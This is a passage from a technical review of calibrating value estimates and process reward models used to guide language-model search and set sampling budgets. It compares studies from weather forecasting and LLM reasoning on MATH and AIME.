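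*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in weather and economic forecasting, where the public judges forecasts mainly after a disaster. In the paper's simulation, a forecaster with the best available information had a mean squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each forecast had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators can safely group cases by forecast but should not select them by outcome. Later estimates contain information about the outcome, so keeping only the responses that survive them is a weaker form of the same mistake. In the example, this selection would reward an estimator that gave all 1,000 prefixes 0.8.

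Finishing a random subset of the rejected prefixes corrects the selection bias in the sample. Suppose the software finishes a random 10% of the 500 dropped responses, without guidance and outside the main search, and about 10 of those 50 pass. Each represents ten dropped responses, so the estimated pass rate is (400 + 100) / 1,000, or 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. The chance of finishing a response can depend on its value estimate, as long as the software records that chance and it is never zero. In a longer guided search, the kept prefixes also need separate unguided completions, because later guidance would change their outcomes.

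The random continuations would also help with training. An estimator trained only on prefixes that the decoder keeps can correct its overestimates, because the overestimated prefixes go on to fail. When an estimate is too low, the decoder rejects the prefix, so the evidence that would correct the error never appears.

### When more search finds fewer solutions

If high estimates partly reflect errors, searching more candidates gives the decoder more errors to choose from. Hariri and colleagues note this risk for any rule that always takes the highest score. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. With independent normal errors of equal variance and normally distributed values, the selected candidate's true value still rises as candidates are added, though more slowly than its estimate. But if 2% of candidates are worthless and score 0.95, while the others are worth 0.5 and score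 below 0.9, the decoder picks a worthless candidate 15% of the time with eight candidates and 73% of the time with 64. These errors would add less than 0.02 to the average squared error across all candidates.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a reversal of this kind. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve problems from MATH and from GSM8K, which contains school-level arithmetic. A beam search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, and either a value model trained on final answers or a process reward model chose among them. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and compared it with the coverage of the same number of complete, unguided solutions.

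The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage on MATH with guided search minus its coverage with unguided sampling, in percentage points. In the last two rows, the training data excluded problems of the level tested.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
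| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search helped in every row when it produced one solution and hurt in every row when it produced 32. On MATH, unguided sampling overtook the value model at four solutions. The comparison also favors search, because it matches the number of finished solutions rather than computation. With eight candidates per kept path, search generates roughly eight times as many steps.

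The reversal happens partly because solutions from a single search share their early choices, including any mistakes. Suppose a search makes an early mistake it can't recover from on 20% of problems and solves the rest. Its coverage is 80% no matter how many solutions it returns. Independent unguided attempts that each succeed 30% of the time reach 76% coverage with four attempts and 83% with five.

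Yu and colleagues attribute most failed searches to bad selection. They ran rollouts from all the candidates, including the rejected ones, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search had generated valid candidates at some step but kept none of them. This measure probably overstates how many failures the value model causes on hard problems. If a rollout from any of the 64 candidates at a step has a 1% chance of success, each candidate has a 15% chance of at least one success in the 16 rollouts used for MATH. Even a perfect estimator that kept eight candidates would have a 28% chance of keeping no valid ones, and some of the other 56 would almost certainly be valid.

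Yu and colleagues got better results by choosing candidates partly at random. They converted the value model's scores into probabilities and sampled candidates from them, with a temperature that controlled how much the scores mattered. At the highest temperature, 10, the search was more likely to keep at least one valid candidate than when it kept the model's top eight, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on the unseen levels. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate at that temperature is at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one, so the choice is almost random. Counting whether any valid candidate is kept favours variety, but coverage does too.

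These results concern 7-billion-parameter models, and Yu and colleagues didn't test larger verifiers or more training data. They also suspect that noisy labels weakened their process reward models. Coverage matters most when a program can pick out the correct solution at the end, as in theorem proving, because without such a check, 32 varied solutions may be less useful than a single good one.

Guided search can also do better than sampling. In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) train a value model for code on tree searches by the same language model it later guides. On programming benchmarks, their guided tree search was more accurate than choosing among complete programs with a process reward model. The value model also picks the final program, so the comparison measures the accuracy of a single returned answer rather than coverage.

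## Does recalibration improve decoding?

Recalibration uses a model's past errors to adjust its estimates without changing the model. Weather centres routinely correct their forecasts this way before issuing them, which they call post-processing. Developers can do the same with value estimates, but whether this improves the text depends on how the decoder uses the estimates.

### Correcting each lead time separately

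Sop Nkuiate and colleagues describe separate corrections for each site and lead time as common practice. Their method predicts a normal distribution of temperatures with

$$\text{mean} = a_0 + a_1 \bar X, \qquad \text{variance} = b_0 + b_1 s^2,$$

where $\bar X$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the ensemble. They choose the four constants that give the lowest CRPS on past forecasts. The constant $a_0$ removes a steady bias, $a_1$ can reduce the ensemble's influence where it is less informative, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ adjust the spread. This improved both a physics-based and an AI-based ensemble at every lead time.

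Forecast errors can change abruptly with lead time. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), the average bias rises sharply from the starting hour to one hour later, so applying the same adjustment to both hours would be wrong for at least one of them.

However, separate corrections have less data to learn from. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, compared 20 networks, one for each lead time, with a single network that received the lead time as an input. The separate networks had a lower CRPS on the training year (0.824 against 0.856) but a higher one on the following year (0.965 against 0.949). Both approaches did much better than the raw ensemble, which scored 1.198. *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature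 predictions via deep learning* (2024) concludes instead that early and late lead times differ enough for specialised models to do better.

Separate corrections can also introduce jumps between neighbouring lead times, a problem that *"The Simplest Idea One Can Have" for Seamless Forecasts with Postprocessing* (2024) addresses. Such jumps would make value estimates inconsistent, because the estimate would change whenever a response crossed from one lead-time band to the next.

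Correcting overconfident forecasts usually makes them less sharp. In Baran and Mihalina's data, the raw ensemble's range averaged 4.4 degrees and contained the observed temperature 70% of the time. The single network's intervals averaged 6.6 degrees and contained it 94% of the time, close to the intended 96%.

### Three simple corrections

Park and colleagues tested three standard methods on process reward models. *Temperature scaling* is the simplest. The scorer computes one raw score for "good" and one for "bad", and the method divides their difference by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability:

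$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}} - \ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 2$, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.2 becomes 0.33, and 0.5 stays the same. In the earlier example of 100 prefixes, groups with these estimates passed 70%, 15% and 40% of the time. The correction moves the first group's estimate closer to its pass rate but the second group's further away. Murphy's reliability term falls from 0.0235 to 0.011, which is about the lowest any temperature can achieve here.

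Temperature scaling can't move an estimate across 0.5, so it can't correct a scorer that gives 0.9 to prefixes that pass 10% of the time. Process reward models make this kind of error on AIME problems.

*Histogram binning* divides the scores into equal intervals and replaces each score with the pass rate of its interval. *Isotonic regression* also replaces scores with pass rates but derives the groups from the data. In the example, either method would eliminate the reliability error on the data used for fitting.

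Recalibration methods affect rankings differently. Temperature scaling preserves the order of all scores. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores but can make them equal. Binning gives every score in an interval the same value, and it can reverse the order of two intervals if the higher one has a lower pass rate in the fitting data.

### Which decisions a correction can change

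Recalibration is unnecessary for choosing the best of several candidates with the same lead time, because the choice depends only on how the estimates rank them. Temperature scaling would leave every such choice unchanged, even if it made the estimates perfectly reliable.

Corrections that differ by lead time can change comparisons between prefixes of different lengths. Suppose estimates are 0.2 too high early in a response and 0.2 too low late in it. An early prefix estimated at 0.75 then looks better than a late one estimated at 0.70, but their corrected estimates are 0.55 and 0.90. Two early prefixes would keep their order. Such a correction could therefore help best-first search and would also affect a decoder that backtracks. None of the recalibration studies discussed here tests it with either method.

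Recalibration helps with thresholds only in some cases. If a score of 0.8 always corresponds to a 50% pass rate, a developer who wants to drop prefixes below 50% can set the threshold at 0.8 without recalibrating the scores. In the example with errors that depend on lead time, a 50% pass rate corresponds to a score of 0.7 early on and 0.3 later, so no single threshold works. Calculating how many attempts to make requires the probability itself.

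### Learning a correction from rollouts

Park and colleagues' method retrains a small part of the process reward model. They fitted this part to eight-rollout pass rates on 500 problems from the MATH training set. They did this separately for each base model, so the correction can reflect which model will finish the response.

Instead of one score, the retrained network outputs three *quantiles*, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The 10% quantile is meant to be a cautious estimate, with the true value below it in only 10% of similar cases. For a quantile level β, the training loss is

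$$\beta \max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the pass rate in the rollouts and $\hat r$ is the network's output. At β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output down.

Each label is a pass rate from only eight rollouts, and the sampling noise makes the low quantile more conservative than intended. Even if every prefix in a group had a value of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of their pass rates would be 0.25. The network learns this noise as if it were variation in the prefixes' values.

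With the 50% quantile as the estimate, the correction reduced the Qwen scorer's squared error for all six base models on both MATH500 and AIME. For R1 Qwen 7B, the error fell from 0.148 to 0.083 on MATH500 and from 0.414 to 0.069 on AIME. The three simple methods often helped with weaker models such as Llama 3.2 1B, but generally did poorly on AIME. A curve fitted to MATH problems corrects a score of 0.9 by the same amount on every problem, whereas the retrained network can also use the question and the position of the step. Part of the gain on AIME may come from giving hard problems low estimates, which helps to set a budget but not to choose between continuations.

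A simple correction may be enough when the scorer judges finished work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used 100 labelled examples to reduce a judge's expected calibration error on individual steps from 0.073 to 0.011. One correction also transferred across several subjects, but not to code. Answers with scores above 0.9 were right 87% to 94% of the time on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% to 76% on code and graduate-level science. The paper attributes the result on code to the judge reading the code without running it, so that it can miss cases where the code fails.

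### Deciding how many attempts to make

Park and colleagues' budget rule sets the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance of at least one success. If the true pass rate is 0.2, a 99% chance requires 21 attempts. An estimate of 0.5 would give only seven attempts, which include a correct answer 79% of the time. An estimate of 0.1 would give 44, which meets the target but wastes computation. Because overestimates do more harm here, Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile as the pass rate.

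If the true value is below the estimate in at most 10% of cases, the probability of at least one success is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89. This guarantee holds only if the problems are similar to those used for fitting and the number of attempts is unlimited. The experiments allowed at most 64 attempts, which is too few to meet the 99% target when the pass rate is below about 0.07.

The table shows accuracy with the Qwen scorer. The correction affects only the number of attempts, because the final answer is always chosen using the original scores.

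| Problems and base model | One attempt | Best of 64 | Adaptive, uncorrected | Adaptive, corrected | Share of 64 attempts used after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| MATH500, R1 Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
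| AIME, R1 Llama 8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 97% |
| AIME, R1 Qwen 7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the correction made the adaptive rule usable. Without it, the software stopped after about one attempt because bare questions received near-perfect scores, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. With corrected estimates, R1 Qwen 7B nearly matched best-of-64 sampling using an average of 20 attempts per problem, or 31% as many. A fixed 20 attempts for every problem might do almost as well, so that would be a harder comparison.

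The AIME results are difficult to interpret because the large changes in accuracy probably don't come from the budgets. R1 Qwen 7B lost 8.7 percentage points while making only 4% fewer attempts, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 7.2 points while making 9% fewer. Llama 3.2 1B made all 64 attempts under both methods and still scored 0% with one and 1.7% with the other. The adaptive scores average 100 trials, whereas the fixed-budget scores appear to come from one selection for each of only 60 problems. Corrected estimates save very few attempts on AIME because the rule gives the hardest problems the most attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could instead decline to answer such problems or pass them to a stronger model.

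The benefit also depends on the scorer. Math-Shepherd's uncorrected scores for bare questions were less extreme, so the budgets based on them were already useful. With Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500, these budgets gave 84.4% accuracy with 9% of the full compute, while corrected budgets gave 83.5% with 10%. With ReasonEval and R1 Qwen 7B, the correction doubled the number of attempts and lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 70.2%. The budget rule is designed to produce at least one correct answer among the attempts, but the scorer must still select it, and ReasonEval selected less accurately from larger sets.

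Park and colleagues also use corrected estimates to adjust either how many prefixes beam search keeps or how many continuations it tries from each. On MATH500 with R1 Qwen 7B, ordinary beam search scored 82.8%, while the version that varied the number of continuations scored 87.4% with 37% as much compute. Each result comes from a single run, and they don't test adaptive beam search with uncorrected estimates, so the gain may come from searching less rather than from better calibration.

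### Uncertainty about the pass rate

An estimator may give a prefix a value of 0.5 because it is confident that half of all continuations pass, or because it cannot tell whether the prefix is good or bad. A single attempt has the same chance of success in both cases, but the right number of attempts differs.

Suppose the true pass rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Given the average of 0.5, the budget rule makes seven attempts, which would be enough for a 99% chance of at least one success if the rate were exactly 0.5. But seven attempts almost always succeed when the rate is 0.9 and succeed only 52% of the time when it is 0.1, so the overall chance of success is 76%. Reaching 99% takes 38 attempts.

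*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) sets budgets by averaging the chance of success over a distribution of possible pass rates, as in this calculation. Quantiles trained separately can cross, so that the 90% quantile is lower than the 50% one. The paper's estimator prevents this with *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another that moves values the least overall. When the values are single numbers and movement is measured by squared distance, the a solution always preserves order, matching the lowest values with the lowest and the highest with the highest. The estimator uses this property to learn a rising curve of quantiles from the process reward model's internal activity, and it can give any quantile without retraining.

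With the Qwen scorer, optimal transport reduced squared error by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, while the same paper's version of quantile regression reduced it by 25% and 47%. The comparison favours optimal transport because it uses the mean of that method's distribution but the median from quantile regression, and squared error is lowest at the mean. The quantile baseline was also a single layer on top of a frozen scorer, whereas Park and colleagues retrained parts of the scorer. AIME is the better test because the MATH500 figures include problems used for training.

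On AIME, the corrected estimates were still poor. For R1 Qwen 7B, the error fell from 0.716 to 0.295, but always forecasting zero would give an error of about 0.14 or less. With Math-Shepherd on AIME, the method raised the error for the same base model from 0.172 to 0.466, and quantile regression raised it to 0.310. A correction learned on one set of problems can therefore make estimates worse on another.

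Li and colleagues' BetaPRM gives each prefix a mean success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which indicates how certain the model is about that mean. The standard deviation of its belief is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

At $\mu = 0.5$, this is 0.25 if $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 99. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.5 either way.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on problems that combine images and text. They used it to choose among 16 complete solutions by average step score, minus a penalty for steps with uncertain scores. Unlike a simple recalibration, this penalty can change rankings. Compared with a standard process reward model, BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on which of four networks they trained as the scorer. Detection of wrong steps improved slightly with two of the networks, worsened slightly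 with one and stayed level with the other.

The concentration $\kappa$ is probably better for comparing prefixes than for measuring uncertainty exactly. Li and colleagues add a training penalty equal to $\kappa$ times the gap between the predicted mean $\mu$ and the observed pass rate. Even when a $\mu$ of 0.5 is exactly right, the pass rate in 16 rollouts differs from it by about 0.10 on average, so the penalty still lowers $\kappa$.

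Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, report another case in which the model with less accurate forecasts chose better solutions. BetaPRM had a squared error of 0.225, against 0.209 for a standard model, but its average accuracy at choosing the best of 16 solutions was slightly higher, at 55.7% against 55.0%.

Qiao and colleagues also separate the estimator's own error from the effect of changing the base model. If $V_1$ is a prefix's value under the model that produced the training rollouts and $V_2$ is its value under the model that will finish the response, then

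$$\hat V - V_2 = (\hat V - V_1) + (V_1 - V_2).$$

Better training can reduce the first difference, but the second remains even if the estimator learns $V_1$ perfectly. The method trains several scoring heads, gives more weight to those that predict rollouts well for similar prefixes, then shifts weight towards the lowest scores. It had a squared error of 0.173 and chose correctly 56.5% of the time, better than both other models. With adaptive budgets of up to 16 attempts, its accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 54.9% for the standard model. The main comparison omits the number of attempts each model used, so it doesn't show whether better calibration saved computation.

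### Deciding when to stop

Li and colleagues use BetaPRM's uncertainty to decide when to stop generating solutions. Their system samples a small batch and calculates a cautious and an optimistic score for each solution. It stops if the leading solution's cautious score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it cuts another strong solution at a doubtful step and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points across eight comparisons.

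The baseline used the same procedure with a standard process reward model and took $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the uncertainty, where $p$ is the model's score. This measures the randomness of a single attempt, so it is always highest at $p = 0.5$, however certain the estimate of the pass rate is. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. The two systems also had different scorers, so some of the advantage may come from the scorer rather than the better measure of uncertainty.

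A developer who needs only a stopping decision can calibrate that decision directly. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Small linear classifiers use the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether its current answer matches the one it would give after using its full thinking budget. The procedure starts with a threshold that allows a lot of thinking, then uses held-out problems to test thresholds that stop the model progressively earlier. It keeps the last threshold for which a statistical test still supports the claim that the error rate is acceptable.

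This procedure only needs the classifier to output a score that works with the chosen threshold, not a reliable probability. It reduced thinking by up to 60% without loss of accuracy on problems like those used for calibration, but by at most 20% on other test sets. The statistical guarantee holds only when new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so it doesn't cover the other test sets.
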